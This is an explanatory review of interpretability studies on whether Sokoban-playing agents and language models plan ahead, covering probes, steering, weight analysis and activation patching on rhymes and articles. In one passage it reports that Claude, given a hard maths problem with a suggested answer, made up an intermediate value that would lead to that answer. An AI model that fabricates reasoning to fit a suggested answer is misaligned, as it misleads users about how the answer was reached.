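Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The routes they decoded with probes predicted the agent's later actions steadily better over those ticks. Some improvement is unsurprising, because a state closer in time to an action usually predicts it better. However, the agent also solved more levels with the extra time. Early in training, versions of the agent whose routes were easier to decode generally also benefited more from the five idle steps.

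The researchers also varied how far ahead the agent had to look. They built levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate point but blocks the corridor. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half the levels without any idle steps. With 14 squares, it needed three idle steps to reach that rate. The probes showed a path growing backward from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once this path reached the entrance. This would be expected if the agent had to discover a distant consequence before it could act on it. But since information spreads mainly between neighbouring squares, any process in which the far box affects the first move would probably take longer in a longer corridor.

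### Writing in a longer route

The third condition requires the routes to influence the agent's behaviour, and here the researchers could rewrite them. They did this by steering. To make a square represent label *k*, they added the direction that a trained probe had learned for that label, *w*_*k*, to the square's activations *g*:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*_*k*.

Consider one of their levels for testing box routes. Three boxes stand next to targets, and a fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers then intervene as follows:

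1. At every step, they add the direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, so that these squares represent that no box will leave them.
2. At the box's starting square, they add the direction for the first push of the long route, which in one level is "right". They stop doing this once the box has moved off.
3. They let the agent play on. The attempt succeeds only if the agent finishes the level and takes the box along the long route.

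The researchers wrote in only the first push of the new route, and the agent had to supply the rest. In example levels, the arrows decoded from its activations after four steps followed the long route.

They tested agent routes in the same way, using levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. They built 25 levels of each type by hand, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five sets of probes.

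| Layer edited | Agent route | Agent route, random control | Box route | Box route, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often in most cases, though their results varied widely between sets. This may be because the levels offer only two routes, so an edit that merely disrupts the short one can send the agent along the other. The clearest result for boxes is therefore in the third layer, where the trained directions worked 80.6 per cent of the time and the random ones almost never did. When the researchers left out the "never" edits, which close off the short path, success fell much further for agent routes than for box routes. This suggests that much of the success with agent routes came from closing off that path.

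These results show more than that the agent uses the information, because its behaviour changed to match the new content. The agent also still finished the level, so the edits had not simply damaged it. The later pushes along the long route are some evidence that adding "push right" to a square does more than make the agent push right there, and another experiment provides stronger evidence.

Bush and colleagues returned to levels with a corridor, using 200 that the agent never solved without extra time. They marked the corridor's entrance as a square that the agent would later step onto, but did not edit the representation of the box beside it. If the agent is going to walk through the entrance, the box must not end up there. The edit was highly successful in the second layer, where it led the agent to push the box aside and solve levels it would otherwise have failed. In the same layer,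 directly editing the box's route worked no better than a random edit. The researchers had specified only where the agent would step, and the agent moved the box to fit that plan. This is good evidence that the edited state guides action, whether it represents the world or the agent's own acts.

### Why a second group got weaker results

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on another DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), using difficult standard levels instead of hand-built ones. Their probe could predict over 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps in advance. But when they edited the box direction at a single square, the agent's next action followed the edit only 49.3 per cent of the time. When they edited the agent's own direction, its next action followed the edit 7.1 per cent of the time.

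Many of the box edits called for a disastrous move, such as pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave, and the agent tended not to follow these edits. The researchers therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious deadlock. This success rate was 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent's direction. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

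A player who wanted to solve the puzzle would also drop a ruinous plan, so some of these failures are compatible with the action-guiding role. But inconsistent activations could equally explain them, since the researchers edited one square and left the old route in place on all the others. Bush and colleagues had edited the whole short route and repeated this at every step, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

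Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. It loses points for this, but its represented plan improved faster during these circles than at other comparable moments. Making the agent stand idle for the first six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling, for at least 30 steps, in 60 per cent or more of levels. The agent had apparently learned in training to put off moves it couldn't undo until its plan was further along.

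### How the weights build a route

A probe can show that a route is present without showing how the network constructed it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the construction through the network's weights. Each of the three layers keeps 32 numbers per square, and each of those numbers forms a grid across the board, called a channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 carry parts of routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

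To test this reading, the researchers reset selected channels at each step, erasing what they had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Resetting the 59 route channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Resetting the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and resetting a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the channels directly also steered the agent better than editing along the earlier probes' directions. The success rate was 86.3 per cent for box channels and 53.2 per cent for agent channels, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for the probes. The researchers think the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the route. They attribute the agent channels' lower score to those channels mattering only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

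The network starts building routes at the boxes and targets, where it activates short pieces of route. Small grids of weights then extend these pieces. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other weights extend routes backward from the targets. The weights that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. The weights thus contain part of a model of how boxes move, although nobody gave the agent one.

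Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing its last few squares. Another route can then grow from an earlier junction. If two routes for one box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

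Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other networks that they had trained separately. They also used what they had learned to improve the agent. On boards much larger than those used in training, long routes faded before they were complete, and the agent failed zigzag levels bigger than 15 by 15. When they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the agent could solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Their account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

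### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

Evaluation has the weakest support of the three conditions. Bush and colleagues tested the other two across thousands of positions and hundreds of levels, but they show evaluation mainly through examples, in levels they designed to make the routes easy to see. In five cases, a better route replaces an unworkable one, and in another five, the plan stops sending two boxes to the same target. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way round in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three out of five. These examples show that routes change, usually for the better, but not that the agent predicted where each route would lead and chose between them on that basis.

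In a 2024 study of the second agent, Taufeeque and colleagues tried and failed to train a probe to read off a value for each plan. They also found no sign of several complete plans present at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value.

The later work on the weights makes this conclusion less clear, because it found rival routes present together and a mechanism for choosing between them. The researchers liken the strength of a route's activations to an estimate of the route's value, but that strength doesn't reflect length, even though the agent loses points for every step. In one test, they started the agent with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The agent took the longer one. When they left the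 longer route three squares short instead, it took the shorter one. The agent normally favors short routes because they are completed sooner.

The agent therefore seems to evaluate whether a route will work, without separately estimating how long it would take. That is enough for the second condition if predicting that a box will reach its target or hit a wall counts as predicting consequences. It is still less than a person does when they compare two workable plans and choose the shorter one.

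There is also some causal evidence for this thinner kind of evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for moments when part of a route faded sharply after a neighbouring square turned negative, then made the negative activation positive, as though nothing stood in the way. The route persisted in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other functions. In the level they describe in most detail, the planned route then ran through a wall. This resembles the chess experiment in which Leela became less likely to capture a pawn after researchers marked it as defended, but here the researchers measured the agent's route rather than its next move.

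## Does a language model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

The Sokoban agents learned from rewards that could come many moves later, so planning a route had an obvious benefit. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word of existing text, so the benefit of looking further ahead is less obvious. Rhyming verse is a good test of whether it does so anyway, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before, and the words leading up to it can make a sensible rhyme easy or impossible to find.

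Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude could have written as far as "starving" and only then found a word that made sense and rhymed with "grab it", or it could have chosen "rabbit" at the line break and written the line to end with it. Both methods could produce the same couplet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out expecting to show that Claude didn't plan ahead.

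### Preparation or by-product?

Researchers already knew that a language model's activations carry some information about later words. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the activation at the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and inserted it into the model as it processed an unrelated prompt. If the model then wrote "New York City", that one activation must have carried information about all three words. The method worked best when they optimised the second prompt. At the best layers, they could recover later words with more than 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for guessing from pairs of neighbouring words.

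*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for such results. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the current one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what the current word requires, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, a model that has identified New York in order to write "New" already has what it needs to write "York".

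Ordinary training allows pre-caching, because it adjusts the computation at each position to reduce errors at later positions too. Write θ_*i* for the parameters as the model uses them at position *i*, and ℓ_*j* for its error in predicting the word after position *j*. The training signal is then

Σ_*i* Σ_*j*≥*i* ∇_θ_*i* ℓ_*j*.

Wu and colleagues removed the terms in which *j* is greater than *i*, so that training no longer encouraged the model to prepare for later words. A small GPT-2 model trained this way had an average error of 3.40, compared with 3.28 after ordinary training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had an error of 5.33. The model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier words without any training to prepare for later ones, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

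Pre-caching became more important in larger models, though, and networks clearly learned it in an artificial task that they could hardly do without it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reported further support for breadcrumbs in Google's Gemma 2.

These results are averages over ordinary text, so they could miss occasional cases in which preparation matters. Rhyme might be one. At the line break, Claude's next word is "His", and representing "rabbit" would do little to help predict it.

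### Tracing a word back through the model

Lindsey and colleagues studied what happens at the line break using a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Single units in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers approximated part of the model with features, as Lin and colleagues did in their chess study. Their substitute uses 30 million features and replaces the small networks that process each position separately. They labeled features by reading the passages that activate them.

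For a particular prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

A_*s*→*t* = *a*_*s* · *w*_*s*→*t*,

where *a*_*s* is the activity of *s* and *w*_*s*→*t* is the strength of its connection to *t* on that prompt. These contributions add up, so the researchers can start from the word Claude wrote and work backwards to the features that promoted it.

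Suppose Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The trace comes from the substitute model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about Claude and test it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

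### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude came to end a couplet with "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected the word's sound and meaning to come together only at the end of that line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features. The "rabbit" features then contributed to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next word. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) points out that the researchers did not rigorously study how Claude represents the sounds themselves.

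In *forward planning*, the model forms a state that causes a later word. In *backward planning*, it also uses that state to choose the words that lead up to the later word. To look for backward planning, the researchers traced the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the line break also contributed to "like", by activating features that usually come before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a convenient way to connect a man's hunger to a rabbit.

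### Changing the planned word

The researchers then intervened at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a new line ending in "habit", with the earlier words changed to fit. When they also injected a feature for "green" from another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although it no longer rhymed.

They also tried the "green" edit at other positions, one at a time, but it changed the probability of the final word only at the line break. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that adding "green" anywhere makes Claude more likely to say it. The line break matters here much as the rook's future square did in the chess experiments.

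To test whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem, the first line described the moon casting its light, and Claude's original second line ended in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", it wrote that the moon lit "the path of a lone white rabbit". In both cases, Claude wrote a new lead-up that fit the injected word, rather than adding the word to the end of the original one.

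Some of the other lines were less natural, such as one in which a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green". In another poem, the researchers injected "rabbit" and got a line ending in "hare", which they count as a success. This suggests the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling or sound.

Changing the represented word changed both the line's ending and the words leading up to it to suit the new word. Claude's internal state at the line break therefore guides what it writes, at least in the poems where the edit worked.

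The lost rhymes complicate this, however. A poet who wanted a rhyme for "grab it" and thought of "green" would look for another word. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent often ignored edits that would have ruined a level, but Claude usually wrote towards the injected word even though it spoiled the rhyme. Its behaviour made more sense as an attempt to reach that word than as an attempt to write a good couplet. The edit may have been strong enough to override the need to rhyme, or Claude may check for rhyme mainly when it forms the candidate words rather than afterwards.

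### Is one word a plan?

Lindsey and colleagues call this planning because Claude represents more than one possible ending and works backwards from the one it favours. They also found Claude working backwards when they gave it a hard maths problem with a suggested answer. It started from that answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

The couplet experiments don't show planning in the stricter sense used for the Sokoban agents. Claude represented possible last words, but there is no evidence that it represented the whole second line at the line break, or that it predicted how a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out and compared it with one ending in "habit". The word "carrot" in the first line might have favoured "rabbit" by association alone.

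Claude appears to look ahead, since its representation of a later word affects the words it writes now. It also has more than one candidate word available, but this doesn't show that it searches through possible lines. Lindsey and colleagues ask how a model could represent a more complex plan, because it can't have a ready-made feature for every plan it might need.

These features are also less specific than "the line will end in green". The "green" feature responds to the word in many ordinary contexts, including misspellings. At the line break, it seems to work as a plan for the ending because of where it is active and how the rest of Claude uses it there. The tracing method can't fully explain that use, because it takes Claude's attention weights as given. The researchers can follow information from the line break to the last word, but they can't say why Claude attends to the line break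 when it produces the rhyme.

### How far can one trust the tracing?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Their substitute model might lack features for some planned words, or Claude might plan in some poems and improvise in others. The 70 per cent success rate doesn't settle this, because it measures how often Claude follows an injected plan, not how often it forms one unaided. The researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

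The substitute also doesn't fully match the model it stands in for. Ameisen and colleagues built substitutes of several sizes for a smaller research model, and tested the largest on prompts where the research model was right but not very confident. The substitute's most likely next word matched the model's in 50 per cent of cases. When tracing a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the substitute could still reach the same answer through different steps.

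This is less worrying because the researchers ran the interventions in Claude itself and labeled the features before measuring the effects. Even if the traced path is wrong in places, editing the features at the line break changed what Claude wrote.

### The same couplet in a newer model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a different method to repeat the carrot couplet test on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewarded descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

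At the line break, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit and possible lines ending in "rabbit" or "habit". The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and took the difference, Δ. They then added this to the original activation *h* at the line break:

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

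where α sets the strength of the edit. With α at 0.5 or above, Claude stopped ending the line in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, and one new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

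The Haiku result supports the original finding without relying on the substitute's features. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker. The researchers suggest that the model's plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several words, or that their reconstruction may be inaccurate. The descriptions can't show which explanation is correct. They sometimes contain false details, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), and one for this couplet mentioned a "white jacket" that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

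Anthropic may not fully trace the couplet in one of its current models soon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has shifted from its long-term programme of fully reverse-engineering models to work with nearer-term uses in safety. Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's weights, but they can apply similar methods to models with public weights. The results so far are mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, reports forward planning but no strong backward planning in the Qwen-3 models.

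## Do other language models plan ahead, or only carry the information?

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme at the line break in a poem and then writes the next line towards it. In 2026, three teams looked for the same ability in models with public weights and disagreed. One team found planning in all 23 models it tested. Another found that larger models in one family write "an" because a noun such as "accountant" is coming, but seldom write a line of verse towards its rhyme. The third found only one model in which the state at the line break controls the rhyme. The teams tested some of the same models, so part of the disagreement must come from how they defined planning and tested for it.

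### Predictable text and planned text

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used a less demanding standard. They counted a model as planning its response if a probe could predict some property of the whole response from the model's activations on the prompt, before it started writing. In one of their six tasks, they gave a model the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal, and the probe had to predict which of four animals the model would name. Other probes predicted how long a response would be, or whether the model would get a question right. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes beat chance on all six tasks, and they still worked on new sets of prompts. They also predicted response length much better than the models' own estimates did.

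Dong and colleagues leave open whether these activations influence what the model writes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen argue that planning requires such an influence. They imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the task doesn't require planning. A response can also be predictable from the prompt alone. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a task in which the length of the model's reasoning is usually proportional to the length of the input, so a probe could predict how long the reasoning will be from the input's length.

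Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. In Llama-3 8B, one of the models from the original study, their probes also predicted the animal fairly well, with macro F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last position of one prompt, in every layer, into the other. If the model had already chosen the animal at that position, the second story should have switched to the first prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they tested, and usually the original animal stayed. The stories also gave the models little reason to choose early. One continuation has "a small, curious fox" run into a garage, but the same description would fit many other animals.

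The patch changed only one position, so a plan spread over several words of the prompt could have survived it. But the state that the probe read did not determine the animal on its own. In the terms used for the chess and Sokoban experiments, the information was available but the model hardly used it.

Probes can predict further ahead than one sentence. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and sorted the main events by whether they changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Using the activations at the end of one event, probes predicted the kinds of at least the next four events better than base rates did. They also beat predictors given only a numerical summary of the story so far when predicting the next event, but not reliably for any later one. Much of what the probes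 detect about later events may therefore be what an attentive reader could guess from the text.

Jung and colleagues then steered two of the models along the direction a probe had learned for social events. At high strengths, steering raised or lowered the share of social events in OLMo's stories, as intended. It had no comparable effect in Gemma, although probes could decode the next event about as well in Gemma as in OLMo.

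A probe can also reach the right answer indirectly. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to use a model's activations to identify a path the model had not taken, and found that a probe could succeed by identifying the chosen path and ruling it out. For reasons like these, all three 2026 teams changed activations as well as reading them.

### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested most of the models both before and after training to follow instructions. They looked for both forward and backward planning, and they call planning successful if an early state helps cause a later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

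To change a rhyme, they compared lines that end in different sounds. Suppose they want a model to rhyme with "pain" after a line that ends in "brick". They average the activations at the end of 85 lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for 85 lines that rhyme with "brick", and add the difference to the model's activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + 1.5 (μ_pain − μ_brick).

They add this vector at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, choosing the position and layer with the largest effect. In one couplet, the first line describes a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, Gemma2 9B wrote that the house had stood for years, "enduring every trick", but with steering, the house endured "sun and rain". In nearly all the models, steered couplets ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered ones ended in the correct rhyme. The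 clear exceptions were two small models that rhymed badly even without steering.

A model could produce the new rhyme by changing only the last word, so Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test to see whether the rest of the line had changed too:

1. The model writes the second line of a couplet.
2. The researchers remove the first line and the last word of the second. What remains might be "And stood for years, enduring every".
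3. They give this fragment to the same model, with no sign that it comes from a rhyme, and let it supply the missing word.

If the word the model supplies rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the fragment itself must lead towards that rhyme. The researchers estimated chance from how often the missing word fell into each of the other rhyme families. All 23 models did better than chance. Steered fragments led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered fragments led to the old one, so steering had changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

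The test doesn't show how early in the line this happens. The fragment "enduring sun and" strongly suggests "rain", but the model might have begun to prepare for "rain" only when it wrote "sun". In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect word choice at only a few points, usually late in the line.

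Maar and colleagues found the same two kinds of effect in answers to questions. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "whale" and "elephant", and steered the models from one answer towards the other. In all 23 models, the article shifted along with the noun, even though it comes first.

A model might choose the article independently of the noun, and the article might then determine the noun. The researchers tested this possibility with a harder question, in which four of seven keys are lost and Gemma3 27B has to say how many remain. The model normally wrote "are 3". When they steered it towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of attempts and "1" in 58 per cent. When they typed "is" without steering the model, it never wrote "1". The steering had therefore changed the answer the model was preparing, and the verb alone did not produce the new answer. But steering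 seldom changed the number in the other questions of this kind.

### Choosing "an" because of the accountant

Hanna and Ameisen also require both forward and backward planning. They explain the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a model forms a state for "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that state stops it from writing "Austin" later, that is forward planning. Backward planning requires that the state also cause the model to write "is", but any competent model would write that word without knowing the capital.

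They therefore chose sentences in which the next word does depend on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because "accountant" begins with a vowel. They gave Qwen-3 models of different sizes 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, about a quarter of which needed "an". The 14-billion-parameter model produced it in more than 80 per cent of those cases, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In similar sentences about numbers, the small models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so their failures don't simply come from being unable to work out the answer.

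The researchers then used the kind of tracing that Lindsey and colleagues had used on Claude. At the word "is", they found features for "accountant" that fed into features promoting "an". To test whether these features mattered, they intervened in two ways:

- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the coming noun to zero. The probability of the right article fell, but only in sentences that needed "an".
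- Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the same features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply in sentences that needed it, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The features for nouns that take "a" made little difference, probably because "a" is much more common and the models write it by default.

These results could have a simpler explanation. The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together, without the model working out which article the noun needs. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output directly but not by changing later features. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the features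 now hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence must therefore pass through other features, including those that promote a particular article.

One objection is that "an accountant" may be a single unit for the model, as "New York" is. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found the same pattern in "there is 1 dog left", where this is less plausible. They also found it in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun. In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for the coming noun and activated those for another, such as "painting" instead of "bird". The smallest model switched to the measure word it had used with the other noun in 20 per cent of cases, and the largest did so in about 52 per cent.

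In the Chinese test, the researchers replaced one future word with another, and the model often chose the present word that suited the replacement. This makes the test especially relevant to action guided by belief. The model was looking ahead, but only by one or two words, and there is no sign that it evaluated possible sentences, as a planner would.

Models probably don't need 14 billion parameters to choose an article by looking ahead. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Just before the models wrote "a" or "an", a probe's five best guesses included the word after the article about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed the part of the activation that represents whether that word starts with a vowel sound. In the best layers, this switched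 the article roughly 84 to 90 per cent of the time. They used ordinary passages in which the model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly, whereas the Qwen-3 models had to work out the noun from a definition. The small Qwen-3 models may therefore have failed because the task was hard for them, rather than because they can never choose an article by looking ahead.

### Rhymes without much preparation

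Verse requires the model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with a full rhyme. They traced the successful rhymes and found little sign of a plan when the larger models begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track its length become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Information about the rhyme then moves forward and affects the last word.

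To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and activated those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is a fairly large effect, since they rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without the intervention. The words before the rhyme often changed too.

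Backward planning requires those words to change in a way that prepares for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen took two versions of each couplet's second line, the original and the one the model had written under steering, and removed the last word from both. They then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered line was no better suited to that rhyme than the original. Without steering, the model finished even the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time.

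The researchers did find hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in simple prose stories, larger models more often wrote a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had a fitting lead-up to the word.

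### The rhyme word and the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where models store a coming rhyme and whether they use it from there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They use the term *planning-compatible representation* when a probe can read the rhyme much better from it than from activations elsewhere, and reserve *causally active planning site* for a place where replacing the activation redirects the model to another rhyme.

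In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme word clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. The rhyme came about eight tokens later on average (a token is a word or part of a word). In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models don't carry this much information about later words in all text. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the line break's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

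The researchers then used activation patching. For example, they might run the model on a first line that ends in "fright", but copy in an activation from a run on the same line ending in "fear". If the model then finishes the couplet with "someone would appear", the patch has changed the rhyme. They used five such pairs of lines and sampled 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when they patched one position in all layers at once.

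| Model | Rhyme word (%) | Line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3 27B responded much to patches at the line break. In that model, patching the rhyme word works in the early layers and largely stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. Patching the line break at the best single layer made the model switch rhymes 63 per cent of the time, give or take about 15 points because there were only five pairs. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads took from the rhyme word, the model switched rhymes 57 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent of the full effect. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

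In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, the rhyme is readable at the line break, but the models don't seem to use it there. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may carry the sound of the preceding word to the line break without any later step using it. This resembles the breadcrumbs explanation for information about later words.

A model that shows no planning at the line break may still prepare for later text. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model to write sentences of a fixed length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". When they patched in the activations for a shorter length, the final word became much more likely at the earlier position. Three attention heads that read the requested length respond more strongly as the end approaches. The model thus tracks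 its distance from the end of the sentence, though that end point comes from the instruction rather than from a plan of its own.

### Did the researchers change a plan or the input?

The studies agree that changing activations at the rhyme word usually changes the rhyme, but we would expect the same result from a model that doesn't plan. Such a model could write most of the second line without preparing for its ending, then attend back to the first line and pick a word that rhymes with "fright". If researchers replaced the activation at "fright" with the one for "fear", the model would pick a word that rhymes with "fear" instead. Much like editing the first line, this would change the information the model uses to pick the final word, even if it had made no earlier choice.

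This is a particular concern in the early layers, where an activation still mostly represents the word at its own position. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the rhyme word typically works best in these layers. They checked whether the steering only swaps one word ending for another. Most of their rhyming words are single tokens, which have no separate ending token to swap, and the results hardly changed when they kept only first lines that end in a single-token word. The steering therefore seems to change a sound that many words share, but the sound of the first line is also part of the input.

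Evidence from the line break is better in this respect, because a line break has no sound of its own. If it carries information about a rhyme, the model must have put that information there. Even so, the model might only be copying what it has read, rather than choosing what to write. In Gemma-3 27B, the three heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word give that word at least 95 per cent of their attention, as expected if they only copy its sound.

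Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. This suggests that the model keeps the sound at the first line break for the coming line. Steering at the line break towards a particular word, "light" or "night", worked less well than steering towards a rhyme family. It changed the word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. These models may therefore store a sound to match, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for possible last words such as "rabbit".

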